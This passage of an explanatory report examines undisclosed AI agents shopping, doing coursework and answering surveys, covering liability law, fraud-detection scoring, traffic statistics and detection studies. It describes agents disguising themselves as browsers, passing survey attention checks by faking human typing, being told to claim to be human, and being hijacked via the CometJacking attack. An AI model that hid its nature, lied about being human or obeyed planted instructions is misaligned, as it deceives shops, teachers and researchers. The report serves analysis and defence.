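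Disclosure could help the customer. If the agent had shown the shop a permission limited to $50, the shop could not reasonably have believed that the customer wanted to spend $450. The customer cannot make that argument if the agent concealed that it was an agent.

### Can the customer cancel because of the error?

UETA's rule about errors doesn't fit this one well. The Arizona Legislature's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual cancel an order that resulted from their own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, provided that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error and they report it promptly. The obvious case is a customer who types 10 instead of 1 at a shop with no confirmation page. Our customer typed nothing wrong, and the shop probably did show a confirmation page, which their agent clicked through.

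Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads the rule more generously, as letting customers reverse a purchase if the operator gave them no way to review it first. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes a similar right. That right could cover a customer who mistyped the instruction to the agent, if a court regarded the agent as the operator's rather than the customer's. But the rule's wording is hard to apply to an error that the agent made by itself. The Stanford article also points out that a customer who sees a review screen and lets the order go ahead has arguably adopted the order. The same goes for a customer who unpacks and keeps all ten blenders.

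A second part of the rule is more promising. If two parties agree on a procedure to catch errors and only one follows it, that party can undo an error the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* gives the example of a customer and a retailer agreeing on a spending limit for the customer's agent. A $50 limit would have stopped the order for ten. But the retailer has to know about the agent before it can agree to check a spending limit.

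For most people, the shop's returns policy will be more useful than any of this law, though they may have to pay the postage.

### When the customer disputes the payment

US law limits what people lose when someone uses their card without authority. The limit for a credit card is $50. For a debit card, it is $50 if the customer reports the problem within two business days and up to $500 after that, with no cap on later transfers if the customer misses a 60-day deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that customers dissatisfied with an agent's purchase, such as the wrong hotel or bag, will use returns and chargebacks, in which the bank takes the payment back from the merchant.

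These limits apply only if the payment was unauthorised. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards, customers who give someone else their card or code are liable for everything that person spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents and treats the question of whether the customer or the bank is liable as largely settled.

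However, the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, wrote in January 2026 that the existing protections have "an Uncertain Application" to agents' payments. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, says in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that the uncertainty is over whether software counts as a person to whom the customer gave the card. It found no guidance on AI agents from the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, when it checked in November.

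Goodwin is probably right about the blenders, whichever way a court answers that question. If the agent is only a tool, the customer made the payment. If the court looks to the agent's operator, which is a legal person, the customer gave the operator access. The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code "or other means of access to a consumer's account", which may well include a shop login that can spend a stored debit card, even if the customer never handed over the card itself. If text on a web page had hijacked the agent, the customer would have a much better case, because a stranger would have caused the payment.

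Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also accepts apparent authority, so the payment would again probably count as authorised. But it lets customers dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people to dispute a purchase this way when they simply dislike what the agent chose. The bank must investigate, and if it credits the customer, the merchant bears the loss in practice. A large merchant can negotiate a contract that makes the agent's payment provider cover such losses. A small merchant usually lacks the bargaining power, and neither can make such a contract with an operator whose agent it has never noticed.

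Visa's rules of 24 October 2026, as Chargeflow summarises them, also make cardholders responsible for any action of an "Agentic Payment Provider", a company that lets agents pay with Visa cards. In return, these companies must follow the cardholder's criteria and keep each order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The rules don't create a separate dispute procedure. They also may not help our customer much, because if the agent uses the card already on file at the shop, Visa sees no obvious sign that an agent was involved.

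The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to change Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. That would help customers most, though someone else would have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

### What the operator may owe the customer

The customer's complaint is with the operator, whose agent ignored a clear instruction. Goodwin finds no statute that settles such disputes, so their outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The blenders are an easy case because "one" leaves nothing to interpret. Goodwin's harder example is an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Few people would want that ticket, even though the user never mentioned connection times.

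Liability will depend largely on the operator's terms of service, which may make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. Those terms don't bind the retailer, which never agreed to them, but retailers can write similar clauses of their own. Target's terms treat purchases by an AI agent as authorised by the customer, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by AI. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce very one-sided terms. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned at an event in September 2026 against using agents to shield companies from blame, but his remark is not a rule.

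An approval step can shift the loss to the user. OpenAI launched a wallet on 13 November 2026 in which US users approve each payment with a check such as Face ID. A user who approved an order that clearly listed ten blenders would have little claim against anyone.

### The EU gives the customer more protection

If an agent buys the wrong blender online for a customer in the EU, the customer can normally cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. It therefore hardly matters who made the mistake, although the customer may have to pay for the return. Under EU law, unfair standard terms also do not bind consumers, which limits how much liability an operator can shift to its users.

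Under the EU's payments directive, whether a payment is authorised depends on whether the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank. Britain's 2017 regulations are based on the same directive, and they usually make the payment provider bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. An agent that exceeds its instructions raises the same doubt as in the United States. The British Treasury asked for views on whether the rules need to change for agents, and had not published its response by mid-November.

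The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), presented on 11 November, is a proposed regulation that would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On first use, consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases, or none. If a consumer chose to confirm anything above $50, for example, the operator would be at fault if the agent made a purchase above that amount without asking.

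If the agent's provider earned a commission from the seller or had another conflict of interest, the agent would also have to ask, whatever the setting. Breaking these rules would be an unfair commercial practice in itself. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

### What the shop could claim over the concealment

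The Ninth Circuit's ruling on computer access left Amazon free to regulate its store "via private terms of service for its users", according to a footnote quoted in McCarthy's post. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) lists breach of contract, trespass to chattels and unfair competition among the claims a website might still bring.

The table sets out, in simplified form, what a shop would have to prove in California, where Amazon sued.

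| Claim | Likely defendant | What the shop must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The customer, or an operator with its own account | A valid agreement, a breach and a resulting loss |
| Inducing breach of contract | The operator | The operator knew of the customer's contract, intentionally caused a breach of it, and so caused a loss |
| Trespass to chattels | The operator or the customer | Intentional, unauthorised interference that harmed the shop's computers or how they worked |
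| Misrepresentation | The operator | A false statement that the operator knew was false and meant the shop to rely on, and a loss from reasonable reliance |

**Breach of contract** is the easiest claim to prove against a customer, but the least worth bringing. IAPP points out that Amazon's rules on agents address customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". But a customer who sent a hidden agent to buy a blender also paid for it, so the shop has lost very little and would rather close the account than sue.

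The contract claim is stronger against an operator that has its own accounts. A judge found that the data company hiQ, which had earlier beaten LinkedIn over computer access, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles. In December 2022, hiQ consented to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, which ended the case. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says that in 2024 Perplexity placed orders for an older feature, Buy with Pro, through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. If so, Perplexity itself had accepted Amazon's conditions, which it may not have done by supplying Comet.

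Inducing breach of contract is the claim that best fits the dispute over hidden agents, because the customer promised to identify the agent but only the operator can make it identify itself. Amazon's letters would help show that Perplexity knew about the promise. Perplexity could answer that the customers already wanted an agent and that it merely supplied one. Amazon would also have to argue in court that its own customers had broken their agreements.

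Proving loss is also a problem. Amazon could point to the advertising that the agent skips, but customers never promised to look at advertisements. It could also claim the cost of tracking and blocking Comet. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, advise retailers to keep records of warnings, blocks, circumvention, security harms and disruption to their business. This is sensible because a retailer without such records may prove a breach but recover no damages.

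**Trespass to chattels** is an old claim that protects movable property, and websites have used it against unwanted traffic to their servers. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), the California Supreme Court required actual or threatened harm to the computers or to how they work. It rejected Intel's claim over a former employee's mass emails, which had not slowed the company's systems, and refused to count the staff time Intel had spent trying to block them. One agent buying blenders would not cause the required harm, but an operator might if its agents ran the same search every minute for millions of users.

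Goldman is wary of making such claims easier to win. Websites need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but they tend to assert more than they need. If they could win such claims more easily, ordinary people would have to check for permission before visiting each site.

Amazon's 2025 complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Silence is usually not misrepresentation unless there is a duty to speak, so a shop would need to identify a false statement. The obvious one is Comet's user-agent string, which names Chrome. But browsers have sent each other's names for decades, and a shop that knows this would struggle to claim it relied on the string as proof that a person was clicking.

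At the appeal hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, Stockopedia reported. A misrepresentation claim can avoid that question by resting on the intent of the engineers and managers who chose Comet's user-agent string. Amazon also says that a Perplexity executive told it Comet was not "agentic". That statement is much clearer than a string of browser names, but Amazon would still have to show that it believed the executive, and it was already objecting to Comet at the time.

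### When courts held the supplier responsible

Ticketmaster v. RMG shows that a company can be liable for software that its customers use. In 2007, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against RMG, which supplied the ticket-buying software, because Ticketmaster would probably win on its contract and copyright claims, among others. RMG had itself used Ticketmaster's website, so the site's terms could bind it directly. An operator whose employees test an agent through their own Amazon accounts may be bound by Amazon's terms in a similar way.

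Goldman asks whether the Comet ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have sued only RMG's customers, or whether the RMG case implies that Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds. The second seems more likely, since the Ninth Circuit left those grounds open. But RMG's software harmed other buyers by helping brokers get past controls meant to give everyone a fair chance at the tickets, while a customer who uses Comet to buy a blender takes nothing from anyone else.

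In Ryanair v. Booking, the airline sued over automated access to the part of its website that requires a login. According to IAPP, the court held that a company that directs or induces someone else's unlawful access can be liable for it. A jury found against Booking.com, but the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 loss that federal law requires. Ryanair appealed, and the companies settled on 26 August 2025.

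IAPP applies this reasoning to the user who directs an AI agent. The comparison seems weak for an individual shopper, because Booking is a large business that profited from the access and could negotiate with Ryanair. The case is more relevant to companies that send agents to competitors' websites. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review the reasoning.

### Is it impersonation?

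Engineers say that software "impersonates" a user whenever it acts with the user's credentials and the service cannot tell the two apart. In that sense, Comet's Assistant impersonates everyone who uses it. In ordinary English, impersonating someone means pretending to be them, usually without their consent. California's law against online impersonation, for instance, applies only when someone impersonates another person without consent and intends to harm or defraud someone.

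By that definition, an agent in its user's own account is not an impersonator. The account holder asked for the blender, will receive it and has to pay for it, so the name on the order is true. But the shop may wrongly believe that a person is clicking or that the browser is Chrome. Amazon's letter to Perplexity objected to "disguising" Comet, which is a more accurate word than "impersonating". The account holder's permission doesn't answer that complaint, because the disguise is aimed at the shop.

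However, an agent gives the site a false name if it posts a review as a neighbour who doesn't know about it, or opens an account for an invented customer. The user's permission makes no difference, since the user has no right to lend out another person's identity. Live chat is a less clear case. If the agent writes "I'm Anna and my blender is broken", Anna may have approved every word, but the employee will think that Anna is typing.

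An outsider can also pose as a known agent. For example, a script that tests stolen passwords on a shop's site can identify itself as Google-Agent. Google, the real agent's operator, is then a victim too, because shops may blame it for the attack. The real agent's user has done nothing wrong and may not have an account at the shop.

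## How do agents in customers' accounts affect fraud detection?

Agents make fraud detection less reliable. Fraud checks look for signs that someone other than the customer is in the account, and a hosted agent such as Muse shows several of those signs even when the customer sent it. A shop will turn away customers who use agents unless it relaxes its rules, which will let more thieves through. Disclosure would ease the problem if nearly all agents identified themselves, but it would not expose a thief who sends a recognised agent into a stolen account.

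### How a shop scores an order

In an account takeover, someone steals a customer's login or session and uses the account. To catch this, shops and banks automatically score each login and payment for risk by comparing it with the account's history and with earlier frauds. Those with low scores go through. A medium score might trigger a code to the customer's phone, and a high one might lock the account.

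Suppose thieves place one in every 1,000 orders at a shop, and the shop looks at three signals. All the figures are made up.

| Signal | Share of thieves' orders | Share of customers' orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 90% | 6% | 15 |
| Data-centre address | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Text entered all at once | 40% | 20% | 2 |

If the signals are independent, the shop can multiply the ratios. For an order that shows all three:

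odds of a thief = (1 / 999) × 15 × 30 × 2 ≈ 0.9

That is a probability of about 47%. Real systems learn from past orders how signals combine, because a thief on a rented cloud server will nearly always have a new device too.

Now suppose the order is for $300 headphones that cost the shop $270. An honest sale earns $30 and a theft loses $270, so the shop breaks even when 10% of such orders are thefts. If 47% are thefts, it should refuse the order or ask for confirmation.

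### What each signal looks like

The table compares typical sessions. There are exceptions in every column.

| Signal | Customer | Local agent such as Comet | Hosted agent such as Muse | Thief with the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Known | Known | New at first | New |
| Location | Usual | Usual | Data centre | Unfamiliar or disguised |
| Typing and pointer | Uneven | Pasted text, jumping pointer | Pasted text, jumping pointer | Human or scripted |
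| Speed | Slow, with pauses | Steady | Steady, at any hour | Often straight to checkout |
| Purchase | Fits past orders | Usually fits | Usually fits | Often easy to resell, sent to a new address |

Shops recognise a returning device by its fingerprint or a long-lived cookie. Comet passes this check because it runs on the customer's computer. Muse fails it on the first visit, but its virtual machine can keep a cookie, so the shop could confirm the machine once and remember it. The fingerprint alone would identify the machine poorly, because an operator's cloud machines tend to look alike and a thief could have one too.

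A common fraud check called impossible travel flags two logins when one person couldn't have travelled between their locations in the time between them. A login from Muse's data centre minutes after one from the customer's home could trigger it. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* counts this among dozens of checks that test whether the user is human. Gradient invests in companies that build browser agents, but it describes the checks accurately.

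A bank may compare the way someone types and moves the pointer with the account holder's past sessions. Both kinds of agent would fail that comparison, but so might a thief or a customer with a broken wrist.

Shops limit how many requests or login attempts they accept per minute, partly to stop scripts that try stolen passwords. An agent that compares 40 pairs of headphones in two minutes can exceed a limit that no person browsing by hand would reach.

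Agents affect the purchase signal least, because a legitimate agent buys what its user wants, while a thief usually wants something to sell. Gifts are harder to tell from fraud. If a customer asks Muse to send $300 headphones to a sister's house, the shop sees a new device, a connection from a data centre, a new address and a product that thieves like. For a bank transfer, the equivalent signals are the payee and the amount.

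A thief can also look like the customer. Akamai's *Commerce security attack trends* describes criminals combining phishing with remote-access malware to take over accounts. The malware lets the thief work through the victim's own computer, so the activity comes from the usual device and address, as it does with Comet. Akamai sells security services, but this technique is well known.

Asking the customer to confirm is safer than refusing, but an agent connected to the customer's mailbox can read an emailed code, and so can a thief who has broken into the mailbox. An approval in an app on the customer's phone is better evidence that the customer agreed.

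### Why relaxing the rules helps thieves

Suppose customers' hosted agents place 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 orders, and all of those orders show all three signals. About 11 of the 100 orders that thieves place also show all three, as do about 12 of the 98,900 orders that customers place by hand. Thieves now account for only 1% of the orders that match the pattern, down from 47% before the agents arrived.

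At 1%, the shop earns more by accepting these orders than by refusing them. It therefore lets through 11 thieves it used to stop, even though its software works as well as before. This gives the other 89 thieves a reason to rent a cloud server and imitate an agent.

An exception for agents the shop recognises by name would be worse still, because a thief could send the same name. A strict shop avoids these losses but refuses 1,000 good orders to stop 11 bad ones. A stolen transfer costs a bank far more than the bank earns on an honest one, so a bank's break-even point is much lower than a shop's. This may be why JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents outright.

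### What the traffic figures show

DataDome, which sells bot detection, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents to its customers' sites in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the previous quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). But DataDome uses "agent" broadly, and half of these requests came from two Meta crawlers that collect pages in bulk.

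Agents that work through a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. Muse made a third of the September requests. Browser agents made less than 1% of all requests that month, even if only a quarter of the three months' traffic fell in September.

Muse made 29.1 million requests between 22 September and 3 October. In a sample of its traffic, 99.3% came from the addresses of cloud companies and content delivery networks, so a shop that distrusts such addresses would suspect nearly all of it. The traffic also rose and fell through the day as people's activity does, which suggests that users were setting the tasks.

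DataDome found that 8.9% of the sampled requests went to sensitive pages. Of those, 81% went to forms and about 10% to login pages, leaving roughly 9% for payment, account creation and shopping carts together, or less than 1% of the whole sample. Jérôme Segura of DataDome said that "a meaningful share lands on forms and checkout flows". This is fair for forms, although some may be newsletter sign-ups rather than bookings. The figures hardly support it for checkouts.

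HUMAN Security, which also sells detection, reports that 85% of agent requests in October went to product and search pages (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). Muse made 59% of all the requests and Comet only 3.6%. Comet's share may be too low, because local agents such as Comet resemble ordinary browsers and a detection company can count only the agents it recognises. The figures also depend on the mix of customers. HUMAN Security's annual study, *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), for example, drew on a subset of the organisations the company protects.

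Other figures from the two companies concern attacks, but they don't show that agents caused those attacks. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *DataDome says bad bot traffic jumped 124%* that malicious bot traffic rose 124% between July 2025 and June 2026 across more than 75,000 sites that DataDome protects. Much of that period came before Muse existed. Rijo (2026) reported in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that AI systems' requests to login pages grew eightfold in six months, but legitimate agents have to open those pages too.

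MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* reports HUMAN's finding that account takeover attempts fell by more than 30% in 2025, while their share of login traffic had its biggest jump in years. If both figures cover the same sites, total login traffic must have fallen even faster than the attempts did. That would be odd for the web as a whole, so the set of sites HUMAN measured may have changed.

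Counts of page requests can show that agents are reaching accounts, but not how many orders turn out to be thefts. Card issuers are better placed to measure theft because they know which purchases their customers later dispute. But they would also need to know which purchases an agent made, and the payment doesn't show this when an undisclosed agent uses the card on file.

### Who pays when a customer disputes an order

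Cloudflare's November 2026 position paper lists 14 problems, including disputed orders, stolen or misused passwords, and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the advertisements. Rijo summarises the paper as arguing that sites bear the cost of nearly all 14. Cloudflare also points out that agents "put up with friction no person would". This weakens some fraud controls, such as the extra checkout steps a shop may add to discourage people from trying one stolen card after another.

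Cloudflare sells controls for agent traffic and gives no figure for the amount of that traffic, but its claim about who pays is still plausible for card disputes. In a chargeback, the shop loses the payment after shipping the goods and usually owes a fee as well. The law may ultimately make the customer bear the loss, but the shop first has to show that the customer, or someone acting for them, placed the order.

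A hosted agent weakens the shop's evidence in a fraud dispute. Visa introduced a rule in 2023 that lets a shop answer a fraud claim by pointing to two older purchases that the customer did not dispute. The disputed order has to match them in at least two details, including either the device or the network address. If a customer who has always shopped from home has Muse place an order, neither the device nor the network address will match, even if the account and the delivery address do. The shop may then lose the dispute even though the customer asked for the order.

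With a local agent, the device and address match the customer's, so the shop has better evidence that the order came from the customer. But if the agent bought the wrong thing, the same evidence hurts the customer's case, because it suggests that they placed the order themselves. A record showing that an agent placed the order and what the customer had approved would help whichever side is telling the truth.

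Agents that buy through the operator's own accounts cause a different problem, with returns. Kaba complained in a letter to Perplexity that customers who had bought through accounts Perplexity managed might struggle to return goods to Amazon. When the order is in the customer's own account, the customer can at least find it and start a return.

### Advertising that nobody sees

Amazon charges for showing ads to people, so it has to remove views by software before billing advertisers. In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon says it "must invest engineering resources to detect and filter out these non-human impressions" (ad displays), as quoted by PPC Land. These views differ from ordinary ad fraud, in which someone runs bots to earn money from false views. A person who shops through the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser wants a product, and the ads load because they are on the page.

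eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $19.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, so Amazon has a large business at stake. It has probably lost little of this revenue to outside agents so far. Kessler (2026), in *A Federal Court Just Let AI Agents Shop Amazon on Your Behalf*, writes that most brands cannot yet see agents' orders in their data. Kessler, who works for an agency that advises Amazon sellers, adds that Amazon has not told sellers how its filter works or which agents it catches.

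Perplexity answered that Amazon really objects to shoppers' agents because they don't look at its ads. This and Amazon's own explanation can both be true. If Amazon bills advertisers for ads that agents load, they will stop trusting its figures, but if it leaves those ads out of the bill, nobody pays for the space.

Filtering is also less straightforward than the complaint implies. A user watching Comet's Assistant work may see an advertisement even though the session looks automated. Sellers pay for many of Amazon's advertisements only when someone clicks. If an agent clicks an advertisement for headphones and buys them, the seller has gained a sale and has little reason to object to the charge. But if the agent opens ten sponsored products and buys none, the sellers have paid for an agent's clicks without gaining a sale.

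Disclosure would help more with miscounted views than with theft. An operator gains nothing when Amazon counts its agent's views as human, so accurate labels would remove most of these errors. Amazon would still need its filter to catch other bots.

### Outsiders who claim to be a known agent

A site that treats known agents more leniently gives outsiders a reason to impersonate them. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 16.4 million requests in January and February 2026 that falsely claimed to come from Meta-ExternalAgent, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. Together they equal about 0.3% of the 7.9 billion agent requests DataDome recorded in those months. Meta-ExternalAgent is a crawler that has no reason to access users' accounts, so most of the impostors were probably seeking public pages.

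DataDome also sent a visitor with a fake ChatGPT-style name to about 700,000 sites. The company's *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) reports that 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged it. Many sites want visits from ChatGPT, and opening a public page doesn't give a visitor access to an account. The test shows that most sites accept a name without checking it, but not how many would do so at login or checkout, where checking matters far more.

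The same publication reports that 80% of AI agents do not properly identify themselves. DataDome includes agents that give a name without proving it, so the figure does not measure how many agents hide their identity.

Signed requests work well against bots that pose as a known agent, and Visa's and Mastercard's schemes both rely on Web Bot Auth for this, as Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*. Rijo notes that before Meta began to sign some of the requests from its agent, Muse, shops found it hard to tell Muse from impostors. An impostor needed only a cloud server and an ordinary browser to pass as Muse.

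### How much would disclosure help?

In the shop example, 1,000 agent orders hid about 11 thefts among them. If some agents sign their requests, the shop can handle those orders separately and look again at the unsigned ones that show all three signals. Where *s* is the share of agent orders that carry a signature, the share of thieves among the unsigned orders is:

11 / [11 + 12 + 1,000(1 − *s*)]

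| Share of agent orders signed | Unsigned orders that match the pattern | Share of them placed by thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,023 | 1% |
| 50% | 523 | 2% |
| 90% | 123 | 9% |
| 99% | 33 | 33% |
| 100% | 23 | 48% |

The shop's break-even point was 10%, so even when 90% of agent orders carry a signature, it still does slightly better by accepting the unsigned ones. The benefit comes almost entirely from the last few operators to join. Other assumptions would move the turning point, but under almost any of them a few undisclosed agents can hide a few thieves. A voluntary scheme may therefore do little for fraud detection for some time, even if the largest operators join. However, today's market is unusually concentrated. Meta and OpenAI made 89% of the agent requests HUMAN saw in October, so two companies could bring the shop most of the way to the turning point.

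The calculation also assumes that thieves' orders are unsigned. But a thief with a stolen password could open an account with a recognised agent, enter the victim's login and ask it to buy headphones. The operator would sign the request correctly, and the shop would see a familiar agent in a customer's account. The data-centre address would not count against the order, because every order from that agent has one. If shops check signed orders less carefully, thieves will start using recognised agents.

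A signature also doesn't help when someone hijacks the customer's real agent, because the agent, device and user are all genuine and only the instruction comes from the attacker. Kaba's letter cites reports of one such attack, CometJacking, in which a single click could let an attacker use Comet's assistant to steal data.

Some companies that sell identity checks evidently think identity alone is not enough. Experian, the credit bureau, offers checks on shopping agents and in October 2026 added DataDome's monitoring of what each agent does during the session (Rijo, 2026, *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*). Both companies profit from this view, but it is right, because a thief can use a recognised agent.

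A shop can often tell a customer's agent from a thief by asking the customer to approve the agent once, before its first order, from a device the shop already knows. A thief who has only the password would fail this step, though one with malware on the customer's computer might pass. The agent's operator may be able to catch some of the thieves who pass, because it might notice that a user who joined yesterday has added the logins of 40 different people, while a shop sees only one unfamiliar login to one account.

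## How do undisclosed agents affect services that rely on a person being present?

A shop earns the same from a sale whether the customer or an agent places the order, but some services need a person to take part. A quiz is useless to a teacher if the student didn't take it, and a researcher who pays for an opinion needs a person who holds it. An undisclosed agent can defeat the purpose of such a service even when it works in a real person's account with their full permission. Researchers have repeatedly shown that agents can do these tasks, but they know much less about how often agents do them in real accounts, and much of the harm is still inferred.

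### Coursework in a student's account

Most online courses run on a learning management system, such as Canvas, Blackboard or Brightspace, where students take quizzes, hand in assignments and post in discussions. A student can log in, open an agent such as Comet and tell it to finish the week's work. The agent then works in the student's own account with the student's permission.

Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) says that no vendor, including Blackboard, can reliably detect an agent in a student's account, "much less block one". McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* also describes agents as currently undetectable in Brightspace.

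Blackboard's statement that agents "cannot be identified" goes too far. A classifier built by Wang and colleagues told agents from undergraduates almost perfectly by how they typed and scrolled. But a college needs a lower error rate than a shop does. If 300 honest students each take 12 quizzes, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of sessions produces 36 false alarms. Each could become a misconduct case, and a student has no easy way to prove who was at the keyboard. Blackboard's weaker claim, that agents cannot be "reliably" detected, is therefore defensible.

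Colleges can block agents where they control the student's device or the whole network, as Blackboard noted in an earlier statement. Schools that hand out laptops might manage this, but most university students use their own. Colleges can also use a lockdown browser, which shuts off other software during a test. The University of Missouri System's *The scope of the problem* recommends this, along with supervised work in class, but warns that a lockdown browser is not a complete solution. Students also seem unlikely to use one for a whole term of reading quizzes and discussion posts.

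Some colleges want the vendors to do more. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), from the online course network of California's community colleges, describes pressing Instructure, which makes Canvas, to build tools that detect and block agents. The colleges' central office was also testing network restrictions on agentic browsers. On Canvas's forum, a user who posted a request titled *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas* complains that Instructure had marked an earlier request "Will Not Consider".

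Blackboard's preferred remedy is for operators to sign their agents' requests, and it promises administrators tools for tracking signed agents if they do. This would expose students who use a mainstream product without much thought, but it would be less effective against students who switch to an open-source agent that no company signs for. Signing is also hardest for agents that run in the user's own browser, which are the ones students are likely to use.

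The evidence on how many students use agents to do their coursework is poor. *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises a New York Times report of 10 August that some American students hand entire online courses to agents and spend the time on their phones or on games. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills demonstrates an agent completing quizzes and lists similar demonstrations by other educators. Neither source estimates the share of students who do this. These students very likely learn less, but how much less is unknown.

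### Can agents pass as survey respondents?

Survey platforms pay people small sums to answer questions for researchers. To catch careless respondents and bots, researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on one line of a list.

The attention checks used in online surveys no longer work well. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The agent invented an age, income, education and home state for each simulated respondent, remembered earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with occasional typos. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

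An agent doesn't need a leading model to pass a survey's attention checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models 600 times on a survey site they had built. All three passed the attention checks on both question pages every time. The site's code helped them because it specified what kind of answer each field accepted.

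Both experiments used invented respondents on the researchers' own surveys. They show what an agent could do once it had an account, but not how it would get one or whether anyone uses agents this way.

Cost used to be one reason not to use agents to answer surveys. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agent set-ups, each of which took the same survey 40 times, with 3,242 people. The three fully open set-ups ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, while the human participants earned £0.75. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught none. Comet and ChatGPT's agent could be detected because they pasted text, which the open set-ups never did.

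Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people best, but they compared the average agent with the average person. Two groups can differ clearly on average while any single respondent remains hard to classify. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested detectors on individual respondents and found that they did little better than chance on surveys completed by agents with an assigned persona. Comparing patterns across all of one respondent's answers improved the score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.75 is still too low for a researcher to fairly refuse to pay someone.

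### Asking the agent

Researchers can also ask survey respondents whether they are using AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried this with browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. They sent each agent to three versions of a survey about drones and privacy, 30 times per version. The table shows how many of the 30 attempts were completed.

| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
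|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Asks people not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Blocks copying and pasting | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When asked to complete a survey, Gemini always refused, and Claude refused if the survey asked for real people's opinions. Perplexity admitted using AI in 27 of its 28 completed surveys and Claude in 34 of 35, though each named the wrong product once. In a third of the attempts, the agent was prompted to finish the survey "naturally without being detected", which made Claude and Perplexity less likely to complete it.

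The agents that Rilla and colleagues tested were instructed to identify as human, and they disclosed using AI far less often. Six of the nine set-ups never did, and only the one running Gemini 2.5 Flash did so often, in 40% of its runs. Asking directly therefore seems to detect agents when people hand over a survey without thinking about it, but not when they tell the agent to lie.

### How often do agents answer real surveys?

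*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) has the best design so far, because the researchers first tried their tests on 211 people whom they watched answer in person. They kept five tests that people rarely failed and agents often failed. All the commercial agents they ran without human help failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people.

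They then recruited respondents on seven platforms. On Prolific, which many academics use, 6% failed at least one test. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), 41% did. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag a share *f* of people, and a share *F* of all respondents fails, the share of agents is:

(*F* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

That gives about 4% on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. Both estimates are probably too high, because people at home can paste in a chatbot's answer, which the supervised group in the room could hardly do. The difference between Prolific and the supervised group could also be due to chance, since it is based on 12 people out of 200 on Prolific and 5 out of 211 in the supervised group.

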